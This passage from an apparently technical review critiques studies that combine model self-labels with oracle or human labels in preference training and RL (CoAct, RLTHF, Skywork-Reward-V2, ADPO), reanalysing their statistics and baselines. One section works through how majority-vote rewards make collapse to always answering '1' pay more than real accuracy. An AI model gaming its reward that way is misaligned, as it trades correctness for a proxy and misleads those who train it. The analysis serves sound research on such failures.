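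Early gains can also be misleading. Qwen2.5-3B gave 260 correct answers in the required format before training and 288 after 20 steps. If we also count correct answers in the wrong format, the total went from 291 to 289. The model had learned to present its answers properly, and its mathematics had not improved. After 40 steps, the total was down to 261. (The paper gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

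Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B originally found the correct remainder of a polynomial division, −13x + 3, but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 steps of training with the token-entropy reward, it gave the correct answer concisely. After 80 steps, it added up the coefficients incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

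Words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" became rarer over training, which fits this account. But this change can't fully explain the decline in accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, the frequency of these words hardly changed after step 20 under the self-certainty reward, while accuracy fell by another five points.

Models that started with more varied output gained more. When the researchers blended the original Qwen2.5-3B with its instruction-trained version, blends close to the original improved and the others barely did. Each round of self-labelling tends to make a model's output less varied, so it may leave less to gain from the next round. The evidence for this is indirect, since these experiments used small models and did not test majority voting.

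### Preference training over four or five rounds

CoAct showed no collapse in its four rounds. Xu and colleagues report that the average share of votes for Llama3-8B's chosen answer rose steadily on all three datasets. However, the caption of the corresponding chart describes a different quantity, the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. The two quantities would diverge in a collapse, so it matters which one the chart shows.

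Other figures suggest that the loop worked well. The reported correlation between consistency and correctness rose over the four rounds, and Llama3-8B's test accuracy on both math sets improved each time. The oracle agreed with 79.7%, 81.3%, 82.6% and 81.1% of the model's GSM8K labels in successive rounds, so wrong labels did not accumulate, though they became only slightly rarer. If consistency rose by more than a point or two over these rounds, the model's confidence in its GSM8K labels grew faster than their accuracy.

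Four rounds are too few to rule out a later collapse. Each round uses a quarter of the math problems, so four rounds make about one pass through them. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, training on MATH collapsed only after more than two passes.

CoAct also changes its labels much less often. It trains for up to ten passes over each round's pairs before taking new votes from the model, so its labels stay fixed for hundreds of updates, much as in the stable variant with fixed labels. It also keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out problems with known answers, a form of early stopping that would hide any drop in accuracy late in a round. A longer experiment would have to report accuracy at the end of each round as well as at the best checkpoint.

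A loop without fresh human labels can also leave accuracy nearly unchanged. When Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues ran RLTHF this way for five rounds, the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF stayed within 1.5 points of its starting value. The kind of collapse seen on DAPO could not happen, because the reward model only ranks existing answers. In CoAct, the model also writes the answers, so it can raise its own consistency by changing what it writes.

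### What fresh oracle labels can do

Correcting a mistake is easier early on. In the example at the start of this section, the correct answer's weight relative to the wrong one initially needs to grow by only a third for it to win the vote. After four rounds, it needs to grow about 21-fold. Once the correct answer is ahead, later self-labels reinforce it, so an early correction can have a lasting effect even if the oracle never sees that kind of problem again.

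New labels also update the reference set that CoAct uses to search for confident mistakes, which matters because an old set would reflect what an earlier model could do.

Fresh labels can also show whether confidence has become a worse guide to accuracy, provided that every round includes a random sample of pairs with similar scores. Suppose the oracle checks 100 random labels per round, each with at least seven votes out of eight, and finds five errors in the first round and 15 in the fourth. The difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that high scores have become less reliable. An increase from five errors to eight could easily be chance. A project with 300 labels per round can therefore detect a serious loss of reliability, but not a small early decline.

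Mixing a few verified answers into reinforcement learning is a natural extension, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest it for future work. A rough calculation shows that a small share may not remove the incentive to collapse. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts agree with the majority, 40% are correct, and the number 1 is the right answer to 2% of problems. If 10% of the problems have verified answers, the average rewards are

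$$\text{current behaviour: } 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

$$\text{always answering 1: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.902$$

Collapse still yields a much higher reward. To reverse this, the verified problems would need nearly ten times the weight of the others, or would need to be just over half of the total. But even a few verified answers would reveal the collapse, because accuracy on those problems would drop to 2%.

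### Problems that the model writes itself

CoAct also uses the oracle's answers to produce new training problems. It keeps the confident pairs whose order the oracle checked and confirmed. It then shows the model a random selection of their prompts as examples and asks for one new, solvable problem of similar difficulty. The model labels the new problem by its own vote, and the resulting pair must meet the usual threshold.

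These examples are a good starting point for writing new problems. CoAct sent them to the oracle because they looked unfamiliar, yet the model can apparently handle them, so similar problems could extend the range it can solve. Adding these new problems raised Llama3-8B's final accuracy on all three datasets.

Each physics round draws 500 original problems, but in round four Llama3-8B trained on 1,415 pairs. With one pair per problem, at least 915 of those pairs, or 65%, came from problems the model had written. The oracle never checks these pairs, so it could not correct errors in most of the training set.

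There may have been few examples for the more than 900 accepted problems. If the 84% error rate among the 150 flagged physics pairs counts reversed labels, only about 24 pairs were left as examples. If the rate counts wrong chosen answers, more pairs may have been confirmed, but some would be for problems the model can't solve.

The threshold then favours easy problems. Suppose half of the new problems are easy, with 90% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 20% correct and the wrong answers scattered. Nearly all the easy problems get at least four matching votes for the correct answer, compared with about 6% of the hard ones, so about 95% of the accepted problems would be easy. A hard problem is much more likely to be accepted if many attempts misread it in the same way. If half of all attempts make the same mistake, the wrong answer reaches the threshold 64% of the time.

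Favouring easy problems has some benefits, since training on the easiest third of DAPO was more stable and still improved results on harder tests. But those problems came from an existing collection. When a model writes its own, each round's examples depend on what it could solve in the round before, so the range of problems can narrow. To counter this, a project could keep a fixed share of original problems in every round, including hard ones with oracle labels. Sending a random sample of the new pairs to the oracle would also catch common misreadings and unanswerable problems.

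### Moving the threshold between rounds

CoAct keeps its threshold at four or five votes out of eight in every round. If the model becomes more consistent without becoming more accurate, a fixed threshold admits more and more wrong labels, as in the table above. The image classifier of Wang, Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these errors by raising its confidence threshold each round.

RLTHF, by contrast, leaves out fewer doubtful self-labels in later rounds. It lowers its back-off ratio from 60% in the first three rounds to 40% in the fourth, 20% in the fifth and 10% after that.

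A falling threshold makes sense if outside labels are making the self-labels more accurate, and a rising one makes sense if training on self-labels is mainly inflating the model's confidence. Both can happen in the same project, so it is safer to set the threshold from the error rate in a new random sample than to fix a schedule in advance.

### One large batch of oracle labels or several small ones

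With several batches, the model can learn from the first oracle labels before the method chooses which pairs to label next. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues compared this with collecting all the human labels at once. By the fourth round, batching had improved the reward model's accuracy by up to 4.2%. They suggest that the reward model generalizes from each batch to similar pairs, so later labels can go to the remaining mistakes.

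Reducing the batch size from 8% to 4% of the working data per round brought no clear further benefit, and it required more training runs and more waiting for annotators. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues therefore recommend about two batches.

Concentrating the same number of human labels on a random half or quarter of the dataset also gave better results than spreading them over all of it. The final reward model then labelled the rest of the data. An eighth was too little, probably because it contained too narrow a range of examples.

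The advice to use two batches may not carry over to CoAct. RLTHF works on a fixed set of answers, so labels from the first round still apply to the same pairs in the fifth. In CoAct, the model writes new answers every round, and a label on an old answer may no longer address the model's current mistakes. Using all the oracle labels at the start would also leave none for checking later whether high consistency still means high accuracy. Xu and colleagues used 300 oracle labels in each of CoAct's four rounds and did not compare this with other ways of dividing the 1,200.

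## Comparisons with self-labelled and human-labelled training

A combined method is worth its extra steps only if it beats both letting the model label everything and training on the oracle's labels alone. Four studies test parts of this comparison on language models or reward models, but none tests all of it.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a combined method raises a model's accuracy from 24% to 44%. If self-labels alone would have raised it to 43%, the oracle labels were worth only one point. If the oracle labels alone would have raised it to 43%, the self-labels were worth only one point. The gain over the starting model is 20 points either way, so researchers also have to train the same starting model on other sets of labels:

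- self-labels only, on the same prompts, to measure what the oracle adds
- oracle labels only, with the same budget, to measure what the self-labels add
- oracle labels on every pair, to measure what the method gives up by saving labels
- random labels, to measure how much the model improves from preference training of any kind

Runs with random labels are rare but useful. Lee, Zhou and colleagues found that a math model improved even when trained on pairs that marked an incorrect solution as better than a correct one. Galatolo and Beloucif included a control in which they assigned the chosen and rejected answers at random, so about half of the pairs were reversed.

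Keeping the amount of training equal is harder. With a budget of 300 oracle labels, training on oracle labels alone uses 300 pairs, while a combined method may add self-labelled pairs and train on 1,000. With the same number of passes over the data, the combined method gets more than three times as many updates. Researchers can give the smaller set extra passes, but the model may start to memorize it, so it is fairer to compare the best checkpoint of each run. They should also count the computing cost of generating and scoring answers, because a project could spend that money on oracle labels instead.

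The table shows what each study includes. "AI labels" covers labels from the model in training and from other models.

| Study | AI labels only | Oracle labels only, same budget | Oracle labels on every pair | Equal number of training pairs | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct | no | yes | no | no | GPT-5 with the correct answers |
| RLTHF | yes | no | yes | yes, in the final DPO training | human labels, some reversed by a reward model |
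| Skywork-Reward-V2 | yes | no | yes, in the first round | no | people |
| ADPO | no | roughly | yes | yes, against full oracle labelling | labels from an existing dataset |

### CoAct against active learning

Xu and colleagues report average improvements with CoAct of 13.25 points on GSM8K, 8.19 on MATH and 13.16 on physics problems. These figures compare Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B after four rounds with the same models before any training, and much of the improvement doesn't depend on CoAct. The researchers also trained both models without self-labels, using 300 oracle-labelled pairs per round chosen at random or by one of three active-learning rules. The table gives accuracy after the fourth round.

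| Model and test | Start | Random choice | Best of the four baselines | CoAct | CoAct's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | 23.53% | 34.57% | 39.41% | 43.58% | 4.17 |
| Llama3-8B, MATH | 4.62% | 12.07% | 13.07% | 14.46% | 1.39 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.69% | 9.62% | 14.87% | 15.97% | 1.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.39% | 93.57% | 94.58% | 94.84% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.17% | 70.89% | 70.89% | 75.71% | 4.82 |
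| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.92% | 44.12% | 52.48% | 53.96% | 1.48 |

The paper's introduction reports a lead of 4 to 8 points over the strongest baseline in the final round, but the results table shows a lead of 0.26 to 4.82 points, with an average of 2.2.

Three of the six leads are too small to interpret. The physics test has 156 problems, so Llama3-8B's lead of 1.10 points amounts to fewer than two problems and Qwen3-4B's lead of 1.48 points to just over two. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's lead is about three problems out of 1,319. If we treat the two scores in each row as independent, Qwen3-4B's lead on MATH is more than five standard errors, and Llama3-8B's leads on GSM8K and MATH are each about two.

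This calculation accounts only for chance variation from the choice of test questions. Xu and colleagues averaged each score over three test runs, but the runs apparently used the same trained model with different random seeds, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Some of the physics scores also don't fit the description of the test. An average of three runs on 156 problems must be a multiple of 1/468, or about 0.21 points. CoAct's 15.97% falls between 74/468 (15.81%) and 75/468 (16.03%), so at least some scores must come from a different number of runs or problems.

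Part of the gain over the starting model may come from learning to put the final answer in the required format. The Llama3-8B in these experiments had not previously been trained to follow instructions. On MATH, one round of training on 300 random pairs raised its accuracy from 4.6% to 11.4%, and the next three rounds together added only 0.6 points. That pattern would make sense if the model learned the format quickly, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many answers failed because of their format.

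CoAct did worst where the starting model was weakest. After one round on MATH, Llama3-8B reached 8.5% with CoAct and between 11.0% and 11.4% with the baselines, and CoAct did not take the lead until round three. Xu and colleagues attribute the slow start to the model being too weak to label its own answers reliably. Qwen3-4B, which solved 69% of the MATH problems before training, gained 4.7 points in the first round with CoAct, while all four baselines fell slightly below the starting accuracy. Self-labels apparently helped this stronger model more than any choice of 300 oracle labels tested.

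### Better choices or more data

CoAct differs from the baselines in both the pairs it sends to the oracle and the self-labelled pairs it adds. An ablation on Llama3-8B helps separate the effects of these two differences. The table compares the ablation results with the baselines, again after the fourth round.

| Training pairs | GSM8K | MATH | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, oracle labels only | 34.57% | 12.07% | 9.62% |
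| Best baseline, oracle labels only | 39.41% | 13.07% | 14.87% |
| CoAct's choice, oracle labels only | 36.38% | 11.95% | 13.53% |
| CoAct's choice, with model-written problems | 39.85% | 13.34% | 13.89% |
| CoAct's choice, with self-labels on original problems | 41.23% | 12.12% | 15.21% |
| Full CoAct | 43.58% | 14.46% | 15.97% |

With oracle labels only, CoAct's choice of pairs did worse than the best baseline on all three tests, and slightly worse than random choice on MATH. It moved ahead only when the researchers added pairs that the model had labelled by vote, including some from problems it had written itself. The lead therefore seems to come from the self-labelled data rather than from a better choice of pairs for the oracle.

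However, the ablation may understate the benefit of CoAct's selection rule. CoAct uses half of its budget to look for confident mistakes, partly to keep them out of the training set. If the method trains on no self-labels, those mistakes would not enter the training set, so that half of the budget can help only by teaching the model something new. A proper test of the rule would have to keep the self-labels and choose the 300 oracle pairs at random or by the best baseline's rule.

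On MATH, self-labels on the original problems added only 0.17 points, or about nine problems out of 5,000, while the model-written problems added 1.39. Xu and colleagues suggest that the original problems were too hard for self-labelling to work, so the model did better with problems closer to its own level.

Other work in 2026 doesn't settle how much it helps to choose oracle pairs well. Oh and colleagues found that active selection gave no significant gain in win rate over random choice, with the same budget for both. Zhao and Jun (2026), however, report in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that their two new algorithms need fewer labels than existing methods on both real and synthetic preference data.

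Many active-learning methods take their criteria for choosing samples from classical experimental design, such as D-optimality, which reduces overall uncertainty about a model's parameters, and G-optimality, which reduces the largest uncertainty in any prediction. Zhao and Jun argue that these goals don't suit preference learning. They prove a limit on how many labels one of their algorithms needs, and this limit depends on how difficult the problem is. Their findings and those of Oh and colleagues could both be right, because Oh and colleagues tested an older rule. Neither comparison includes self-labels.

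### What CoAct's experiments leave out

The most important missing run is one that uses only CoAct's self-labels. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues raised the GSM8K accuracy of a Llama-3 8B model by 22.7 points in two rounds of voting, without an oracle. CoAct raised GSM8K accuracy by 20.05 points in four rounds with 1,200 oracle labels. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the voting experiment started from a higher accuracy (41.2%, compared with 23.5% for CoAct) and used a different training set. But they leave open the possibility that CoAct's self-labels would have done nearly as well alone.

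The researchers could also have easily tested oracle labels on every pair from the original training problems, since those problems all came with correct answers. This would show how much accuracy CoAct loses by checking only 300 pairs per round. In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, training on votes did almost as well as training on correct answers, which suggests the loss may be small.

CoAct also trained on more data than the baselines, using between 865 and 1,792 pairs per round while they used 300. With batches of 16 and ten passes over the data, 300 pairs give about 190 updates, and the 1,034 pairs in Llama3-8B's fourth round on GSM8K give about 650. Xu and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, so having fewer updates probably mattered less than having fewer different problems. Still, a baseline with 600 oracle labels per round, or with the same 300 and more passes,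 would show how much of CoAct's lead comes from more training.

The baselines may have had less useful pairs as well. In the one that chooses pairs by the reward gap, the model writes two answers to each problem. If each answer has a 4.62% chance of being right, as for Llama3-8B on MATH at the start, at most 9% of the pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer:

$$2 \times 0.0462 \times (1 - 0.0462) \approx 0.088$$

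On average, that is about 26 of the 300 pairs, unless the selection rule favours such pairs. CoAct picks two answers with opposite vote counts from eight, which should produce more pairs with a real difference in correctness. However, the oracle-only run in the ablation used CoAct's pairs and still trailed the best baseline, so this advantage can't have been large.

### Scores on other exams

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over to exams the models had not been trained for: AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice exam). The table compares the trained Llama3-8B models, showing the highest score among the four baselines in each case.

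| Trained on | AIME, baseline | AIME, CoAct | GPQA, baseline | GPQA, CoAct | MMLU-Pro, baseline | MMLU-Pro, CoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.33% | 6.67% | 27.14% | 28.35% | 24.18% | 25.99% |
| MATH | 3.33% | 6.67% | 27.85% | 28.46% | 22.76% | 23.42% |
| Physics | 3.33% | 2.22% | 28.76% | 29.51% | 23.45% | 24.17% |

Xu and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that CoAct generalizes best. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1.11 points, which would fit three runs on 30 problems. If so, the difference between 3.33% and 6.67% is one problem per run. After physics training, CoAct also did worse than the best baseline.

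GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, and no score in the table is more than five points above that. The paper also gives no scores for the starting model on these exams. We therefore can't tell whether any of the training improved the model's scores, only that CoAct scored slightly higher than the other methods.

### RLTHF against full human labelling

RLTHF comes closer to a fair test because the final training sets contain the same pairs and differ only in their labels. It used human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of TL;DR (about 6,500). A reward model trained with the help of these labels then labelled the whole of each dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-3B model with DPO on each training set. For 4,000 unseen prompts per dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before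 DPO.

The table gives the win rates. The columns for TL;DR differ in which model supplied the AI labels.

| Labels for DPO | HH-RLHF, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o | TL;DR, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% | 56.4% |
| AI labels with randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Human labels on every pair, corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
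| Original human labels on every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% | 59.4% |

RLTHF has the highest win rate in every column, and it helps most where the AI labels are weakest. On TL;DR, it gained 6.0 points over the labels from GPT-4o mini but only 3.1 over those from GPT-4o.

Reward model accuracy follows a similar pattern. It rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF with human labels for 6% of the data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR with human labels for 7%. In the runs without human labels, which started from GPT-4o mini's weaker labels, accuracy was near 75% on both datasets after five rounds. In this case, human labels add accuracy that repeated AI labelling doesn't.

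Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also report that each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much with RLTHF as with random choice on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. These ratios imply that the random labels raised accuracy by less than two points. But the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of pairs, because the random version simply mixed human labels into the AI labels, without repeating them or dropping doubtful pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues describe this version as a strawman, and in their ablation the chosen labels did little better when treated the same way.

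They also did not train a reward model on the human labels alone. Nearly 10,000 labels is a substantial training set, more than 30 times CoAct's budget for a round. If a reward model trained on only those labels also reached almost 90% accuracy, the AI labels would have contributed very little beyond helping to choose the pairs.

RLTHF's advantage over full human labelling is less certain than it appears in the table. With 4,000 prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so RLTHF's leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points over the corrected human labels are each about two standard errors.

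Variation between training runs may be at least as large. About a quarter of GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF are wrong by the study's standard, so replacing a random 6% of them with human labels corrects only about 1.5% of the dataset. Doing so raised the win rate by 3.3 points, half the gain from replacing every label. Correcting so few labels should have little effect, so the gain is most likely due to chance.

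Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that their method also leads because it filters out noise and bias that remain in the human labels. This is plausible, but it means that the human labels, which they treat as correct, are not the best ones to train on. RLTHF's reward model disagreed with about one in ten of the human labels on held-out pairs, yet its labels still produced the better language model.

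### Why corrected labels are easier to recover

The corrected labels that RLTHF used as its oracle came partly from a reward model, which had reversed 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR.

Reversing the labels that a reward model disagrees with makes the task easier. Suppose, for example, that annotators compare a short answer with a long one in 100 similar pairs and prefer the short one in 75. A reward model that finds no other difference between the pairs learns to prefer the short answer, which matches 75% of the labels. Reversing the other 25 labels makes this rule match all 100. The rule is no better, but its measured accuracy has risen from 75% to 100%, and a few labels are now enough to learn it.

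After the reversals, every training label in the dataset agrees with the ranking of a single reward model. RLTHF then trains another reward model to recover those labels. Its reward models start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and if the model that corrected the labels did too, RLTHF only had to imitate a model with the same starting point. Labels from individual annotators vary much more than labels from a single reward model.

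The corrections also affect the claim that RLTHF needs only 6% to 7% of the human work. Each label the method requested came from a set corrected with a reward model trained on all 161,000 human comparisons in HH-RLHF, or all 93,000 in TL;DR. A real project that labelled only 6% of its data would have no larger set of human labels to correct them with.

If the reversals corrected random errors, an original label with a 25% chance of being wrong is worth at most $(1 - 2 \times 0.25)^2 = 0.25$ corrected labels. The 9,700 corrected labels in HH-RLHF would then be worth at least 38,600 original labels, or 24% of the dataset instead of 6%. For TL;DR, where 20% of the labels changed, the share would rise from 7% to about 19%. These figures are only a rough guide, because some of the reversed labels probably reflected real differences of opinion rather than errors.

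Training on all the original labels raised the win rate by only 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points on TL;DR compared with training on GPT-4o's labels, so a combined method that recovered the original labels perfectly would have gained very little.

### Human, machine and guided labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues used human labellers, which makes their results more relevant to a real project. They compared human and machine labels within the first round, because the full process took months and each round depended on the one before.

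All versions started from the same seed data, a high-quality set of existing pairs. One version added unverified pairs at random. Another added only pairs that passed a check by several language models, and a third used human checks. The complete method also gave the language models similar pairs with human labels. Checking removes pairs, so the checked versions trained on less data than the unchecked one. Their gains are therefore more convincing than CoAct's, since they can't come from a larger training set.

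Human checks gave by far the largest gain, 2.3 points, while checks by language models alone gave almost none. Guided language models probably added their 0.9 points to the gain from human labels, since the two sum to 3.2, the same as the gain from the full human protocol in the separate annotation experiment. If so, the combination did better than people alone, but the evidence is weak because 0.9 points is not far above the variation between reward models trained on comparable sets of pairs.

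It isn't entirely clear what the version with human checks contained, because Liu and colleagues describe it once as human checking and once as human and language-model checking together. They also don't compare versions that use the same amount of human effort, so the test can't show whether annotators' time would have been better spent labelling more pairs directly.

A larger test followed an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, through the whole process. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the seed data didn't improve scores. With checked pairs, scores rose as the dataset grew. They rose further when the researchers reversed the labels that the process had rejected and put those pairs back.

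Among the final models, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million checked pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding reversed pairs from the 14 million the process had discarded raised the average to 88.6. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8.

These results are good evidence that checking labels is worth more than collecting more of them. They are weaker evidence of how much of the benefit depends on people. The unchecked pairs came from more than 40 public sources, so their poor results don't show what one careful language-model judge could do with the same pairs. No version ran the whole process without human labels, so the human annotators' contribution at full scale can only be inferred from the first round.

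### How many labels ADPO saves

Ji and colleagues report that ADPO, which uses the model's own labels for pairs the model is confident about, needs about half as many oracle labels as ordinary DPO.

Ordinary DPO's average score hardly rose after the first 35,700 labels. Stopping there would have saved 42% of the labels without any self-labelling, compared with ADPO's 48%. Because the remaining labels made almost no difference, this task provides little evidence that ADPO's self-labels can replace oracle labels.

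The early checkpoint also allows a rough comparison at a similar oracle budget. ADPO's average over six benchmarks is 0.41 points higher, but this lead, like its lead over full DPO, comes entirely from TruthfulQA.

The comparison is rough because the amount of training differs. ADPO made a full pass over all 62,000 pairs, while the early checkpoint came from the middle of a longer run. A separate run planned for 32,000 labels would be a fairer baseline, particularly if the learning rate falls towards the end of training, since a checkpoint from the middle misses that final stage.

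ADPO also has no version trained only on self-labels. Its labelling rule could not have supported such a version from the start, because every reward gap is zero before training. A suitable test would give the model a small set of oracle labels, then let it label everything else without further checks.

### Simulated oracles

Only Liu and colleagues paid people to label pairs for their experiments. The other studies used simulated oracles, which let researchers repeat an experiment cheaply and measure every error. Simulated oracles also avoid many of the problems that make human labels expensive and unreliable.

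In CoAct's main experiments, GPT-5 had the correct solutions when it judged the pairs. Xu and colleagues also ran a version where GPT-5 relied on its own judgement, and the results were similar over all four rounds on the three datasets. They conclude that strong language models can replace human annotators and reduce costs.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because no human annotators took part. GPT-5 can probably solve most of these problems without help, so the two versions of the oracle would give nearly the same labels. The result supports using a strong model as the oracle for problems it can solve, but it doesn't show what would happen on tasks where the model is often wrong or where the right label depends on what particular people want.

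A cheap and accurate oracle also weakens the reason for combining the two kinds of label. If GPT-5 can judge 300 pairs correctly without an answer key, it can judge all 1,675 problems in a round for a few times the price. The budget of 300 then simulates the cost of human labelling rather than imposing a real constraint. The results can still apply to methods that use human labels, but only if people would label about as accurately as GPT-5 did.

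Human raters may not label correctly, especially on the pairs that a combined method sends them. If half of the self-labels on 300 doubtful pairs are wrong, a perfect oracle removes all 150 errors. An oracle that is right 71% of the time, like the majority of human raters on the doubtful sentences in the fact-checking study, leaves 87 errors. That is a net reduction of 63, less than half the benefit for the same number of oracle labels.

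Existing datasets can serve as a different kind of simulated oracle, in which the experimenter hides the labels and reveals one each time the method queries it. If humans supplied the labels, this can preserve their mistakes and disagreement, as the original HH-RLHF labels do, unless the researchers clean the labels first. Ji and colleagues call their data human preferences, but the dataset appears to be a version of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. If so, ADPO saved GPT-4 labels, and the experiment doesn't show how many human labels it would save.
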